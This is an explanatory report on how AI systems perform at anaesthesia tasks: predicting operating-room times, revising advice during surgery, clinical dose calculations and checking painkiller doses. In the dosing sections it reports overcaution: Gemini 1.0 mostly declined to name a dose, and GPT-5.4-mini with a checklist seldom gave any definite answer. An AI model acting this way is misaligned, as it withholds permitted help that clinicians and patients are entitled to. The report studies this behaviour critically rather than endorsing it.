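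| Rosenthal and colleagues, decision trees | Time in operating room | Estimate in the electronic record | 51.8 min | 39.6 min |

Only the last two columns of each row can be compared with each other. An operation in Philadelphia typically occupied the room for 142 minutes, and some took many hours, so a 40-minute error there means something different from the same error in predicting a recovery-room stay.

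The Pennsylvania model's advantage came mostly from making fewer large errors. It cut the share of operations that overran their forecast by more than an hour from 13.8% to 9.7%, and those overruns keep the next patient waiting and the staff late. It put only 213 more cases, about 2% of the total, within 30 minutes of the actual duration. The model was weakest on the 22% of operations for which the hospital had no past times to average. It came within 30 minutes in 35% of them, compared with 59% of the others, but the record's own estimates were that close in only 29%.

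The hospital now shows the model's predictions to its schedulers. A lower average error doesn't guarantee better waiting times or punctuality, and Rosenthal and colleagues plan a separate study of whether these improve.

### Advice that has to change during the operation

Schedulers make these forecasts before the patient arrives. Once surgery begins, the anaesthetist has to reassess the patient continually, and advice that was sensible ten minutes earlier can become dangerous. In a hypothetical case, a patient's blood pressure drops soon after the anaesthetic starts, and a drug that constricts the blood vessels is a reasonable treatment. If the pressure keeps falling and the heart speeds up, the patient may be bleeding, and another dose could delay treatment for the bleeding.

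In *AnesTRACE*, Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems can keep up with such changes. They marked points in recorded operations from public research databases where a change in the patient's state might call for a new decision, then gave nineteen LLMs two kinds of task.

The single-decision task covered 493 moments. For each one, the model read a written summary of the patient's state and answered questions about the diagnosis, the short-term risks, what to do and what to check next. The sequence task had 167 episodes with 517 decision points in all. The model started with the procedure, the time and the recent trend in vital signs, and had to request anything else, such as current drugs or new blood results, through software tools. It could also search guidelines, drug labels, a textbook and the research literature. After the model gave its advice, the program showed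 it what happened next in the real operation, including what the clinicians had done, and asked for advice again.

A separate AI grader compared each answer with the patient's data, a reference answer that anaesthetists had reviewed, and medical sources. It scored correctness, use of evidence and completeness, and separately rated safety as safe, minor, major or critical. The safety rating covered unsafe actions, dosing errors, harmful delays and failures to escalate. Huang and colleagues report the share of answers rated major or critical. Rating safety separately was a good decision, because a model that is usually excellent but occasionally dangerous would otherwise have a good average score.

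| Model | Serious safety errors, single decisions | Serious safety errors, sequences | Response time in sequences (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.4% | 17.5% | 74.3 s |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.8% | 19.2% | 14.4 s |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.4% | 24.3% | 69.2 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.6% | 32.5% | 34.4 s |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 38.5% | 101.4 s |
| Morpheus-32B, specialised in anaesthesia | 56.9% | 66.0% | 86.9 s |

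All 19 models made serious safety errors more often in the sequences than in the other task. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the lowest rate in both tasks, but it made these errors five times as often in the sequences, at roughly 90 of the 517 decision points. Specialised training didn't help much. Morpheus-32B, which its developers trained for anaesthesia, did far worse than Qwen3.5-27B, a somewhat smaller general-purpose model.

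Updating may not be the only cause of the extra errors, because the tasks differ in other ways. They use different cases, and only the sequence task makes the model ask for information. The safety rates for single decisions also cover both the proposed treatment and the plan for rechecking the patient, while those for sequences cover only the treatment. GPT-6 Astra scored slightly better on rechecking plans than on treatments, so including the plans may have lowered its single-decision rate. If the two kinds of answer were equally common and every serious error came from the treatments, its single-decision rate for treatments would be 6.8%, still well below the 17.5% for sequences. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's model, the same extreme assumption gives 18.8% against 24.3%, a much smaller gap. Comparing the first decision in each episode with the later ones would isolate the effect of updating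 better than these totals do.

There is some direct evidence that the models have trouble updating their decisions. When the researchers looked more closely at flawed episodes from five models, ignoring new evidence accounted for 28% to 41% of the flaws, and inconsistency over time for a similar share. At single decision points, the models often misjudged how serious the patient's condition was, which was the largest category of error for GPT-6 Astra.

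### Taking away memory, patient data and reference works

Huang and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They did this with Qwen3.5-27B only.

| Version of the system | Average quality (0–100) | Consistency over time (0–100) | Serious safety errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69.1 | 81.6 | 32.5% |
| Without memory of its own earlier advice | 63.8 | 67.5 | 35.3% |
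| Without guidelines, drug labels and other reference works | 63.2 | 80.5 | 43.8% |
| Without requests for patient data | 48.7 | 79.2 | 54.3% |
| Without any of these | 37.9 | 64.8 | 57.4% |

Without memory, the model's advice became much less consistent from one point to the next, but serious safety errors rose by less than three percentage points. Removing the reference works raised these errors by 11 points, and removing access to the patient's data raised them by 22. For this model, missing facts therefore caused more serious errors than missing records of its earlier recommendations. Removing the patient's data also removed the record of the last treatment the clinicians gave.

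Models that retrieved more patient facts did not always make fewer serious errors. GPT-6 Astra retrieved 62% of the patient facts that the reference answers relied on, yet made the fewest serious errors. Baichuan-M2-32B, a medical model, retrieved 96% and made serious errors at two-thirds of its decision points. Huang and colleagues counted the retrieved facts by automatic matching and call this measure exploratory. Still, the contrast is large enough to suggest that a hospital can't fix a weak model just by connecting it to more data.

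The small model Qwen3.5-9B's rate of serious safety errors also rose from 27.7% to 42.7% when it received the same single-decision cases as graphs instead of text. In an operating room, information arrives largely as traces on a monitor, so a person or another system has to convert it to text correctly before the lower error rate applies.

### How much weight the safety rates can bear

The safety rates depend on the automated grader. Huang and colleagues trained it on about 7,000 judgements and 4,000 ranked pairs of answers that anaesthetists had reviewed, drawn from the same cases as the benchmark. They acknowledge that agreement with doctors on these cases doesn't show that the grader would work on new ones.

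To check the grader, three anaesthetists rated 217 answers, and the researchers compared the doctors' ranking with the grader's. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For safety, the correlation was 0.80 in the sequences but only 0.51 in single decisions, so the lower of GPT-6 Astra's two rates, the one for single decisions, relies on the less reliable grading. Only one anaesthetist rated each answer, so there is no way to know how often two would have disagreed. All the answers also came from five weaker models. A rank correlation also can't validate a percentage, because a grader that rated every answer one step too harshly would keep the same order but inflate the error rate.

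DeepSeek-V4-Pro drafted the test's questions and reference answers, which 11 anaesthetists then corrected. The same model later took the test, and its good results may be partly due to having written the drafts. The anaesthetists spent an average of 47 seconds on each single-decision item and 70 seconds on each item from the sequences, which is little time to notice subtle errors in a fluent draft.

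A recorded patient also can't respond to the model's advice. If the model recommends fluids but the clinicians gave a drug, the next readings show the effect of the drug, not whether fluids would have helped or harmed. Calling an error serious is therefore a judgement about what the advice might have done, and nobody knows how many of these errors would have hurt a patient. The design is still much safer than a live trial and more realistic than a set of unrelated questions.

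Huang and colleagues stress that GPT-6 Astra's response time of 74.3 seconds exceeds the 30 seconds they treat as the operating-room requirement. The 74.3 seconds are the 95th percentile, so the model answered faster at 19 of every 20 decision points. The 30-second limit came from one anaesthetist who worked with the team. It seems reasonable for a collapsing blood pressure but too strict for a gradual change in a long operation, and a single threshold can't suit both situations. Faster answers also need not be much worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered within 14.4 seconds at the same percentile, and its rate of serious safety errors was less than two points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, though the doubt about its head start applies here as well.

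### Written emergencies

A March 2026 study by Hurley, Corbitt and colleagues compared 22 LLMs on seven perioperative crises. According to Cohen (2026), in *Summary of "Benchmarking Large Language Model Performance in Perioperative Crisis Responses"*, the researchers turned entries from the Stanford Emergency Manual into vignettes. Each model had to identify the emergency, then list the urgent steps and what should follow. Three of the researchers marked the answers against a checklist that deducted points for harmful advice, and their marks largely agreed.

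The models did best on two forms of cardiac arrest, which can happen anywhere in a hospital. They did worse on a fire in the patient's airway and on local anaesthetic toxicity, in which the drug from a nerve block gets into the bloodstream and poisons the heart and brain. This is probably because the models had far more writing about cardiac arrest to learn from. If so, they are weakest where an anaesthetist would have the least experience and want help most. As in AnesTRACE, medical training was no advantage, and the medically trained versions scored below the larger general models they came from.

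OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, had the highest score, so the ranking is weak evidence about the systems on sale now. Each vignette also described a single moment, so a model could list the right steps for a cardiac arrest and still fail to detect, two minutes later, that the treatment wasn't working.

### An alarm for falling blood pressure

The best-known prediction tool in the operating room, the Hypotension Prediction Index, is a statistical model rather than an LLM. It analyses the pressure wave from a line in the patient's artery and produces a number from 0 to 100. A higher number means a greater chance that the mean pressure will fall below 65 millimetres of mercury within minutes. Hatib and colleagues published the algorithm in 2018.

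In 2022 Enevoldsen and Vistisen argued that the developers' data selection had made the index look better than it was. The validation compared moments shortly before a drop below 65 with moments from half-hours in which the pressure stayed above 75. A reading of 70 could therefore only come from a patient whose pressure was about to drop. In a real operation, a pressure of 70 often stays there or recovers. With data selected this way, the current pressure alone would predict drops well, and the index might be doing little more than tracking it.

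Early trials had mixed results. The HYPE trial, published by Wijnberge and colleagues in 2020, found less hypotension when anaesthetists had the index and an accompanying treatment plan, but it was small and took place at one hospital. A larger trial by Maheshwari and colleagues in the same year found no difference. Neither trial settles whether the index predicts hypotension better than the simpler baseline, the blood pressure already on the monitor.

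## Wrong formula, wrong patient data, wrong arithmetic

A clinical calculation can fail at any of several steps: choosing the rule, finding the patient's values, converting the units, doing the arithmetic, or rounding and reporting the result. The fix depends on which step failed. Supplying the formula helps a model that has misremembered it, but not one that has read the wrong line of the patient's notes.

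### One dose in five steps

Suppose the 80-year-old woman's team gives up on the epidural and decides to numb a nerve near the skin instead. To avoid local anaesthetic toxicity, the anaesthetist needs to know the largest safe volume before filling the syringe.

Suppan, Fubini and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of 3 Conversational Generative Artificial Intelligence Models*, describe one rule for calculating the maximum dose, which comes from LoAD Calc, an app based on their earlier work. The rule multiplies the drug's limit in milligrams per kilogram by a weight, which is in effect the lowest of the patient's actual weight, the ideal weight for their height, and 70 kg. It then takes off 20% for one risk factor, such as an age of 70 or more, poor kidney function or pregnancy, and 30% for two or more. Dose limits vary, and Suppan and colleagues note that no recommendations are universally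 accepted, so this example uses an invented drug with a limit of 3 mg/kg.

The woman is five feet (152 cm) tall, and the usual formula puts her ideal weight at 45.5 kg, well below her actual 60 kg. Her age and her creatinine clearance of 30.4 mL/min count as two risk factors, so her limit is

$$45.5 \times 3 \times 0.7 \approx 95.6 \text{ mg}$$

The drug comes as a 0.5% solution, which means 0.5 g (500 mg) per 100 mL, or 5 mg/mL. Dividing 95.6 mg by 5 mg/mL gives 19.1 mL, which the rule rounds down to 19 mL. Each row below introduces one error and leaves the other steps correct.

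| Step | Error | Largest "safe" volume |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 19 mL |
| Choosing the rule | No reduction for age and kidney function | 27 mL |
| Choosing the rule | Actual weight instead of ideal weight | 25 mL |
| Finding the patient's values | Kidney result overlooked, so only 20% comes off | 21 mL |
| Converting units | 0.5% read as 0.5 mg/mL | 191 mL |
| Arithmetic | Multiplied by 0.3 instead of 0.7 | 8 mL |
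| Rounding | Rounded to the nearest 10 mL | 20 mL |

The unit error is by far the largest, but an anaesthetist would probably notice it, because nobody injects 191 mL for a nerve block. Volumes of 25 or 27 mL look ordinary, so they are more likely to reach the patient. The arithmetic error gives too low a dose and might leave her in pain. The rounding error puts her only 4.7% over the limit, so it would pass a test that allows a 5% margin.

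Errors can also cancel out. If a model uses her actual weight and a wrong limit of 2 mg/kg, and omits the kidney result, it gets 60 × 2 × 0.8 = 96 mg, which again rounds down to the correct volume of 19 mL. For a patient with the same risk factors who weighs 100 kg and has an ideal weight of 50 kg, the same three mistakes would give 32 mL, when the limit is 21 mL.

### GPT-4's errors in 2024

*MedCalc-Bench* was the first large test of these skills. Khandekar and colleagues assembled 1,047 patient notes, each with a question that required one of 55 calculators, and gave them to eight LLMs. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best. It answered 20.8% of the questions correctly when it had to answer at once, 37.9% when it reasoned step by step, and 50.9% when it was given one worked example for the same calculator. With the example, its accuracy ranged from 77.5% on physical measurements to 27.5% on illness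 severity scores.

Khandekar and colleagues sorted each of GPT-4's wrong answers by the first step that failed. GPT-4 is long out of date, but this breakdown of its errors is still useful.

| First step to fail | Share of all questions, no example | Share of all questions, one worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Formula or rule | 35% | 20% |
| Patient's values | 19% | 13% |
| Arithmetic | 8% | 16% |

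In one arithmetic failure, GPT-4 had the right formula for LDL cholesterol and the right values from the note but calculated 215 − 10 − 77 as 142 instead of 128.

The example seems to have doubled GPT-4's arithmetic errors, from 8% of questions to about 16%, but part of the increase comes from the counting method. If a model picks the wrong formula, its later errors aren't counted, so a model that picks the right formula more often has more chances to fail at the arithmetic. Without the example, GPT-4 got as far as the arithmetic on about 46% of the questions and failed at it on roughly one in six of those. At the same rate, it would have failed on about 12% of all questions with the example. The remaining four points may be because the formulas it couldn't produce without the example also involve harder arithmetic.

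The percentages are approximate, since GPT-4 itself did the sorting. When the researchers checked 200 of its classifications by hand, they agreed with 89%.

Finding the patient's values was hard partly because the notes averaged about 530 words and often described more than one hospital visit. A calculator may also require information that the note never states directly. For example, if a score gives a point for high blood pressure, the reader has to recognise that 160/100 qualifies.

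### Correct totals from faulty working

Khandekar and colleagues marked only the final answer. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) marked the working too, using the same questions. They first removed 108 faulty or outdated records, leaving 940. A second LLM, made by DeepSeek, then checked the formula, the patient's values, the arithmetic and the final answer in each response. A response counted as correct only if all four were right. The accuracy of GPT-4o, OpenAI's successor to GPT-4, fell from 62.7% to 43.6%.

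One of their cases shows how a wrong formula can get through. A man of 57 had a blood sodium of 127 and a very high blood sugar of 527. High blood sugar draws water into the blood and dilutes the sodium, so doctors correct for it. The question specified this equation:

$$127 + 0.024 \times (527 - 100) = 137.2$$

The model computed 127 + 0.016 × 527 = 135.4, using the wrong coefficient and without subtracting 100 from 527. *MedCalc-Bench* marked the answer correct because it accepted any value from 130.4 to 144.1.

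The 5% margin is much looser here than it sounds because 127 of the total comes straight from the note and the calculation adds only 10.2. A model could add anything from 3.4 to 17.1 and still pass. The two mistakes in the sodium formula also had opposite effects, since the lower coefficient made the correction smaller and the missing subtraction made it larger. A percentage margin on the final number is therefore a poor check whenever the calculation makes a small adjustment to a large starting value.

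The fall of 19 points reflects more than hidden errors, because Wang and colleagues also tightened the numerical tolerance, in most cases to 0.005 either way. An answer could therefore fail over a trivial difference in rounding. It isn't clear how strictly the judge applied this limit, since its published instructions were to accept answers rounded to the nearest whole number.

The judge also made mistakes. On 46 sample questions, it agreed with medical experts about the formula 90% of the time but about the patient's values only 78% of the time. The experts agreed with each other on the values 85% of the time. A response fails if it fails any one check, so a judge that is too strict at any stage will lower the score. GPT-4o surely reached some correct answers for the wrong reasons, but the 19 points probably don't measure exactly how many.

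### The steps that failed most often

Wang and colleagues report their most detailed error counts for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, not for GPT-4o. One answer can appear in several rows of the table.

| Type of error | No example | One worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 | 295 |
| Arithmetic | 426 | 455 |
| Missing values | 308 | 152 |
| Clinical meaning misjudged | 305 | 241 |
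| Wrong values taken from the note | 301 | 194 |
| Units not converted, or converted wrongly | 204 | 82 |
| Adjustment for sex, age and so on left out or misused | 148 | 44 |
| Rounding | 11 | 5 |

Formula errors were the most common, as they had been for GPT-4, and the worked example removed more than half of them. It also removed most of the errors in units and in adjustments such as the 0.85 factor for women in the creatinine clearance equation. It did not reduce arithmetic errors, because an example shows a model which calculation to do but doesn't make it better at calculating.

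The model sometimes finds the right sentence but misjudges its clinical meaning, for instance by treating "trace" fluid in the abdomen as none. When the researchers supplied the formulas and had a computer run the arithmetic, these errors fell by only 27%, and wrong values by only 21%.

These counts are less precise than they look in the table. The judge's labels matched the experts' in about three-quarters of cases for formula, arithmetic and extraction errors. Students from medically related fields matched the experts better than the judge did.

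### Local anaesthetic doses from three chatbots

Suppan and colleagues tested the kind of calculation in the woman's example. Between 19 and 24 June 2024, they used the public websites of ChatGPT-4.0, Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini 1.0 to ask about ten invented patients, who differed in build, illnesses and other medicines. For each patient, the chatbots had to calculate the maximum dose of one of three common local anaesthetics, alone or mixed with another. Half the answers had to be in milligrams and half in millilitres. The researchers asked each question once, as a busy clinician might. They took the correct doses from LoAD Calc, and three anaesthetists checked these by hand.

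| Chatbot | Patients given a dose | Doses above the limit | Average excess in those cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4.0 | 10 | 9 | 198% |
| Copilot | 9 | 6 | 217% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 3 | 2 | 140% |

An excess of 198% means almost three times the limit. A few extreme answers pull that average up, but ChatGPT's median excess was still 118%, a little over twice the limit, which is a very large error for drugs with a narrow safety margin. The scoring was also lenient, since the researchers used the lowest figure whenever a chatbot gave a range. Gemini gave the fewest overdoses, but only because it usually declined to name a dose and advised consulting a specialist.

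ChatGPT's four largest overestimates of the maximum dose were all for the four patients who received a mixture of local anaesthetics. The toxicity of these drugs is additive, so each drug in a mixture reduces how much of the other the patient can safely receive. For one patient, the limit for lidocaine in the mixture was 40 mg, but both ChatGPT and Copilot answered 270 mg. Errors this large would be expected if the chatbots calculated each drug's limit as though it were given alone. Lidocaine had the worst results of the three drugs, but both lidocaine patients were receiving mixtures, so the drug itself may not have been the problem.

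Some errors were underdoses. Copilot advised 16 mL of ropivacaine for a patient who could have had 29 mL, and 33.75 mg for another who could have had 123.75 mg. Suppan and colleagues counted these doses as safe. They are safe in terms of toxicity, but too little anaesthetic can leave a patient in pain during an operation.

The overdose rates depend heavily on the rule used to set the dose limit. LoAD Calc is deliberately cautious, and Suppan and colleagues say that clinicians more commonly use a simpler calculation based on weight alone. When they recalculated the limits from actual weight, with no reductions, ChatGPT's overdose rate fell from 90% to 40% and Copilot's from 67% to 33%. A clinician using the simpler rule would therefore have accepted five of the nine ChatGPT doses originally counted as overdoses. The other four are more worrying because they exceeded even the laxer limit, so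 disagreement about the right weight or reduction can't explain them.

The study used only ten patients and one attempt per question, too few for a precise error rate. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also since replaced the versions tested. The study is therefore better evidence of the kind of mistake these systems make than of how often they make it today.

### Nurses and LLMs on the same nine questions

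Few studies show how often people would get the same calculations wrong. In *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025) gave nine questions about children's medicines to 101 nurses from children's and newborn wards between June and August 2024, and put the same questions to three LLMs.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 93.1% | 1,621 s |
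| ChatGPT-4o | 100% | 26 s |
| Claude | 100% | 75 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 67% | 16 s |

Both Suppan and colleagues and Levin and colleagues questioned OpenAI models that summer. Nine of ten doses were unsafe in the local anaesthetic study, while all nine answers to the nurses' questions were correct. The studies used different versions, but their questions differed much more. One of the nurses' questions concerned a 10 kg child with an order for 10 mg/kg of dipyrone, a painkiller, from a bottle containing 1.25 g in 5 mL. With those figures supplied, the chatbot only had to work out that the child needs 100 mg, convert the concentration to 250 mg/mL and divide to get 0.4 mL. The local anaesthetic questions also required the chatbots to know which weight to use, how much to reduce the dose for illness and how to treat a mixture. ChatGPT's perfect score therefore covers only the last three steps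 of a calculation, with easy sums, and is little evidence of how well it handles the first two.

Nine questions are also too few to show that ChatGPT-4o or Claude is more accurate than a nurse. Someone who answers each question correctly with the nurses' average probability of 93.1% would get all nine right more than half the time:

$$0.931^{9} \approx 0.53$$

A model that fails on 28% of such questions would still have about a one in twenty chance of answering all nine correctly. Levin and colleagues report highly significant differences between the groups, but they count 356 participants when only 101 nurses and three LLMs took part, apparently because they included many repeated answers from each model. Repetition can show that a model is consistent, but it doesn't test the model on a wider range of questions.

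The times are even harder to interpret. The nurses' average of 27 minutes has a standard deviation of 140 minutes, so at least one recorded time must have been hours long, probably because somebody left the online survey open. A median would have been more informative. The LLMs' times also exclude the time needed to enter a real patient's details and check the reply. The paper gives the Claude version as 3.0 in some places and 3.5 in others, so Claude's perfect score can't be assigned to either version.

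The comparison shows that people and models can struggle with different questions. The nurses did worst on questions 5 and 8, with 83% and 85% correct, and Llama got both right. Llama failed questions 2, 3 and 4, which at least 91% of nurses answered correctly. All of Llama's wrong doses were too low. If the pattern held more widely, a nurse and a model checking each other's work would catch more errors than two nurses or two models, but nine questions are too few to establish that.

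### What has changed by 2026

Arithmetic has become a smaller problem, at least for leading models that can use other software to calculate. In March 2026, *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* estimated that recalling the formula accounted for about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty, arithmetic for 5 to 13, and finding the patient's values for 3 to 5.

The estimate is based partly on a test of OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Thinking, which had the formula, web search and software tools. It solved 140 of 198 questions that a weaker model had got wrong. If it could also solve the 902 questions the weaker model had got right, its overall accuracy would be at least 94.7%, or 97.4% if questions with a doubtful answer key count in its favour. That assumption is reasonable for most of the 902 questions, but nobody tested the model on them.

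Smaller models still make arithmetic errors when they work unaided. In *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models*, Ocampo Osorio, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) gave two older models from Alibaba's Qwen family the formula and the correct patient values. The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, still got 16.5% of the questions wrong, and the smaller one got 28% wrong. A hospital might choose a model of this size because it can run on the hospital's own computers, without sending patient data elsewhere.

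Unit errors have also persisted in these models. When Ocampo Osorio and colleagues had them write a short program for a computer to run, two kinds of mistake stood out among the remaining errors. The models invented unit conversions for values that were already in the right unit, and they gave points for the neighbouring band of a score. Running the program doesn't correct these mistakes, because they are in the instructions rather than the arithmetic. In the local anaesthetic example, the computer would divide by 0.5 instead of 5 and return 191 mL without an error message.

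Recalling the rule remains difficult even for a much newer model. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, published in October 2026, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by having it write a program for each of the 55 calculators. The programs were run on correct patient values, so neither arithmetic nor a misread note could cause an error. They gave the right answer in 74% of cases when GPT-5.5 wrote them without looking up the rules, and in 95% when it had the rules and could correct its programs against sample questions. Some of the gap comes from the benchmark's own conventions for dates and rounding, which no doctor would need to know. But these 55 calculators are among the most popular in medicine, and their formulas presumably appear many times in a model's training data.

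Models may well find rarer calculators harder. *MedCalc-Eval and MedCalc-Env* (Mao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 709 different calculations in Chinese. The best model without special training, Qwen3-235B, scored 31.1%. The researchers list unit conversion and rules with several conditions among the remaining weaknesses.

AI systems have improved least at reading patients' notes. In the October 2026 study, the complete system combined GPT-5.5's programs with Qwen3-8B, a small model that the researchers had trained to extract values from the notes. The system got 146 of 1,100 questions wrong, and in 80 of these at least one extracted value was wrong. One note described a 47-year-old man with chest pain who took atorvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. The HEART score counts high cholesterol as a risk factor, but the note didn't mention it, and Qwen3-8B failed to infer it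 from the drug. The program then added up the points correctly and returned 4 instead of 5. A larger model might have inferred this, so the 80 errors don't show how well GPT-5.5 itself would read the notes.

The other 66 errors came from the programs, and some are hard to spot. One program was supposed to convert a dose of hydrocortisone, a steroid, into the equivalent dose of a stronger steroid. It first searched the drug's name for "cortisone", found those letters inside "hydrocortisone" and used the conversion for cortisone, a different drug. The division was correct, but the result was 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, about a fifth too low.

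## Failing to apply information the system has

A model that lacks a rule often does much better once it has the rule, as GPT-5.5 did when it wrote its calculator programs. Supplying the rule doesn't help when the model already has it but doesn't use it, or when the question omits a deciding fact and the model answers anyway.

Suppose a chatbot tells an 80-year-old woman's team to wait 72 hours after her last dabigatran capsule, when the American guideline sets 120 hours for her kidney function. Further tests of the chatbot can show why it made the error, which can't be determined from the wrong number alone.

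| Cause | Test | Result that suggests this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the rule | Give it the guideline's text up to the number and let it continue | It can't supply the number |
| The model learned the rule but doesn't recall it | Run the same test, then ask an ordinary question | It completes the text but gets the question wrong |
| The model misapplies a rule it can see | Paste the rule into the question | The answer is still wrong |
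| A patient fact is missing | Leave out her creatinine and ask again | It still names a time |

The test for missing facts also needs the complete question as a control, because a model that always requests more information would otherwise pass.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used the text-completion test to separate facts a model hasn't learned from facts it has learned but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, gave each model the article's text up to the fact, and then asked for the same fact in differently worded questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without step-by-step reasoning. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model succeeded on either of two completion tasks, but as recalled only if it got all four questions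 right. Wikipedia facts are also more likely to appear in training data than a hold time from January 2025, so it remains a realistic possibility that a model hasn't learned an anaesthesia rule.

### Recognising a guideline and following it

Models show a similar gap with medical guidelines. Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, extracted 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines and had an LLM write a conversation around each. In one task, the model had to identify the recommendation in a conversation that already applied it. In the other, it had to continue a conversation, and an AI judge decided whether its reply followed the recommendation. The eight models tested, released between April 2024 and August 2025, identified 71.1% to 89.6% of the recommendations but followed only 21.8% to 63.2%.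 GPT-5 followed the most. DeepSeek-R1 identified the most but followed half of the recommendations.

Recognising a rule is easier than recalling it unprompted, so the difference doesn't measure only unused knowledge. The model may have been able to recognise some of the recommendations it missed but not recall them.

In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b review the medicines of 277 adults in north-west England, using real patient records. The model flagged all 206 patients who needed a change, but its output was entirely correct for only 46.9% of the 277. The researchers attributed 153 of its 178 failures to poor use of context and 25 to wrong facts. One woman took 3.75 mg of ramipril, a blood pressure drug, as a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains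 that dose. The model called this a duplicate prescription and recommended stopping the smaller tablet.

The split of 14% factual to 86% contextual depends on how errors like that tablet one are classified. Normand and colleagues counted 30 such failures, which concern how British healthcare works in practice, as contextual, but also describe them as a gap in the model's basic knowledge. Counting those 30 as factual would raise the factual share to 31%. The most common single failure, in 42 patients, was recommending action before gathering needed information. The model had only coded records, without doctors' free-text notes, and had no way to request more, though it could still have recommended checking first. One clinician judged all the cases while looking at the model's answers, which probably made the model look better than it was. The researchers expected 92% of the failures to cause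 mild harm or none if somebody acted on them, and rated one failure as potentially severe.

### Another dose of paracetamol

Over-the-counter painkillers are a simpler test because their dosing rules are short and public. In *Can I Take Another Dose?*, Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026) built DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen. They took 145 from Reddit, adapted 77 from existing datasets and wrote the other eight.

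Two annotators compared each question with the US package labels. They marked 74 proposed doses as permitted, 114 as prohibited, and 42 as ambiguous because a deciding fact was missing or the answer required clinical judgement beyond the rules. Eight LLMs answered every question five times, and the most common of the five answers counted. The models could answer yes, no or ambiguous, and were instructed to choose ambiguous when they couldn't decide without unsupported assumptions.

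| Model | Accuracy | False approvals | Permitted doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 77.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57.8% | 24.6% | 60.8% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 51.4% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 87.8% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 53.0% | 14.0% | 21.6% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0% | 28.9% | 45.9% | 33.3% |
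| Llama 3 8B | 49.6% | 36.0% | 58.1% | 19.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 44.8% | 60.5% | 89.2% | 7.1% |

A program that always answered "no" would score 49.6% and never approve a prohibited dose, and two of the eight models scored no higher. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B have almost the same accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. Qwen2.5-14B approved fewer partly because it approved few doses of any kind, including only about a fifth of the permitted ones. GPT-5.6-terra's rate is also low partly because it often gave neither a yes nor a no. It approved 17 of the 114 prohibited doses and rejected 55. It must have answered "ambiguous" for nearly all of the other 42, and any exceptions would be ties between its five attempts.

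In one false approval, a Reddit user asked whether it was safe to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol at once, twice a day, and noted that this made 4,000 mg a day. GPT-4o-mini approved the plan because

$$2 \times 2{,}000 = 4{,}000 \text{ mg}$$

which just meets the general daily maximum. But the limit for a single dose is 1,000 mg, so each dose would be double what the rules allow. A dose has to satisfy every limit, and the model checked only one.

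In response to another question, about taking 1,500 mg at once, GPT-4o-mini advised against it and cited the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg. It evidently could recall the limit but didn't apply it when the question included a daily total.

### Adding the rules or a checklist

Kousar and colleagues then repeated the test with additions to the prompt. One was a sheet of drug facts containing the dosing limits and warnings. Another was a checklist of things for the model to check: the strength, the proposed and earlier doses, the time elapsed, the 24-hour total and any missing information. The checklist contained no information about the drugs themselves.

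Giving the models the sheet of drug facts raised accuracy in all eight, by a median of 3.7 percentage points. GPT-5.6-terra gained the most, from 54.8% to 67.0%, so some of its errors had come from not having the exact label rules. However, false approvals fell in three models, rose in three and stayed the same in two. The models still approved 14.9% to 48.2% of prohibited doses when they had the limits. Most of these approvals came from misapplying a rule the model had been given, unless the sheet failed to cover many of those questions.

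The sheet also made six of the eight models worse at recognising ambiguous questions. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 14 of the 42 without the sheet and one with it. *Sufficient Context* (2024) reports a similar effect in general question answering, where models declined to answer less often when given retrieved documents. A page of dosing limits may make a question look complete even though the user hasn't said when they took the last tablet. A hospital that uploads a guideline, as the researchers did for the ten patients with fractures, therefore also needs to test the system on questions that lack a necessary fact.

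The checklist had the opposite effect. In all eight models, it lowered false approvals, by a median of 9.2 points, and improved recognition of ambiguous questions. But accuracy fell in four of the models, most sharply in GPT-5.4-mini.

| Prompt for GPT-5.4-mini | Accuracy | False approvals | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| With drug facts | 65.7% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
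| With checklist | 30.9% | 0.0% | 95.2% |
| With both | 60.4% | 14.9% | 71.4% |

With the checklist, GPT-5.4-mini answered 71 questions correctly, but 40 of these were ambiguous ones, so it got only 31 of the 188 questions with a definite answer right. It approved none of the 114 prohibited doses, but it rejected at most 31 of them, which leaves at least 83 without a clear rejection. It made no false approvals because it seldom gave a definite answer, and it would usually have told a user who asked about a plain overdose only that the information was insufficient.

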